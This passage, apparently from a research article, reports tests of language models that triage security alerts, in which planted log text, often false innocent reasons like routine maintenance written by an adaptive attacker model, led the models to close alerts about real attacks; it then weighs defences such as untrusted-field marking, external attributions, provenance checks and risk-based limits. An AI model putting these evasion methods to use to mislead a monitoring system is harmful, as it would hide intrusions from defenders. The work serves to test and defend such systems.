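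Canale then tested planted text. Fixed commands rarely worked, as in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment. Adding them made flash-lite close one more case and Gemini 4 none. An adaptive attacker, itself a language model, did better. It wrote text for the fields an intruder controls, such as a command line or the stated reason for an action, learned only whether the alert was closed, and tried again.

Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 cases without any planted text. The attacker got six of the other 27 closed at the first attempt and 15 within eight attempts. With the limits on closing alerts, the attacker got eight closed within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed four of 28 cases without planted text. The attacker got another four closed at the first attempt, but none in the next three attempts. With the limits, the attacker got two closed.

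The first-attempt results probably better indicate what an outside intruder could achieve, since such an intruder seldom learns whether an alert was closed. But an intruder could practise on a copy of the same commercial model, much as attackers can develop evasion attacks on a substitute detector. The copy would be less informative without the operator's instructions and background information.

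The texts that worked gave plausible, innocent reasons for the activity, such as routine maintenance, rather than instructions to the model. A model that ignores every instruction in a log may still treat a false statement in it as true, because legitimate administrators write the same kind of statement.

### Defences and the evidence they need

Separating data from instructions helps with only part of the problem. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, marking the log fields as untrusted reduced the success rate of false authority in classification from 68% to 15%, but that of imitated structure in summaries only from 96% to 75%. Marking does little against a false reason, which can mislead the model even when it correctly reads the field as data.

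Computing the attributions outside the language model protects them from planted text. The explainer sends its numbers directly to the dashboard, and the language model receives a copy. If planted text in the log causes the model to leave out the failed logins, the analyst can still see their attribution of 0.60 beside the model's summary. For many alerts, the operator could instead use a fixed template that reports the three largest attributions and their raw values, and includes no text from the attacker. Neither arrangement helps if somebody has manipulated the detector, the explainer or its background data.

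Linking each claim to a raw record makes invented evidence easier to catch, because a program can check that the record exists and contains the stated value. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite specific fields for any benign judgment and that the interface keep track of where each field came from. Canale's results suggest that these checks are not enough. No answer in the triage tests cited an event absent from the evidence, yet the models still closed alerts about real attacks. They either drew the wrong conclusion from real records or relied on a record whose content the attacker had written.

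The operator should therefore also check who could have written the cited record. If the only evidence for a backup is a process name on the suspicious machine, the intruder may have chosen that name. A matching entry on a separate backup server is stronger evidence if the intruder does not control that server too. A reference to a maintenance ticket, which an intruder could also plant, would count only if the ticket existed, covered the same machine and had the right approval. Such context also helped when nobody planted any text. With the tables that link people, devices and services, flash-lite preserved 30% of the attacks, compared with 21% without them.

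The model's own confidence is weaker evidence. Canale also trained a smaller model for triage, and its output gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer because every training example contained that value. A rule that required a confidence of 0.9 to close an alert therefore had no effect. Limits based on the alert's risk still worked, because the earlier stages had computed the risk without the language model.

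Canale's complete system applies such a limit before calling the model. Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts, as do some rare and severe signals. Gemini 4 may close the others only if its stated confidence is high. In three simulated runs, the earlier stages detected 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The other 25 depended on that output, and the model closed none of them while cutting false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

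The perfect result did not hold in three new runs, in which the model lost four attacks. An adaptive attacker failed to hide any of seven attacks from the complete system, but with so few attempts the attacker's true success rate could be as high as about 35%. The simulation also favours the defender, because every system keeps logs and, by default, the records that link them are complete. Even with these advantages, the system detected only 17% of attacks of types its rules had not been tuned for.

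Human review of every alert is safer but slower. In another of Canale's simulations, people who reviewed all alerts contained 32 attacks, with a median delay of 28.7 minutes and 76 reviews a day. Automatic action on the model's verdicts contained 17 attacks, with a median delay of 8.9 minutes and six reviews a day, but two of its 16 daily actions were against harmless activity. Automation is therefore better suited to steps that are easy to reverse, such as ending a session, than to closing an alert permanently.

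Much of the complete system's success came from having several alerts for the same attack. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks also produced another alert that stayed open. In two of the seven adaptive tests, it closed the alert the attacker had targeted, but an alert the attacker could not reach still exposed the intrusion. Password guessing followed by a theft can raise several alerts, but a theft in one long flow with a stolen password may raise only one. If the model closes that alert, the analyst has no other alert to investigate.
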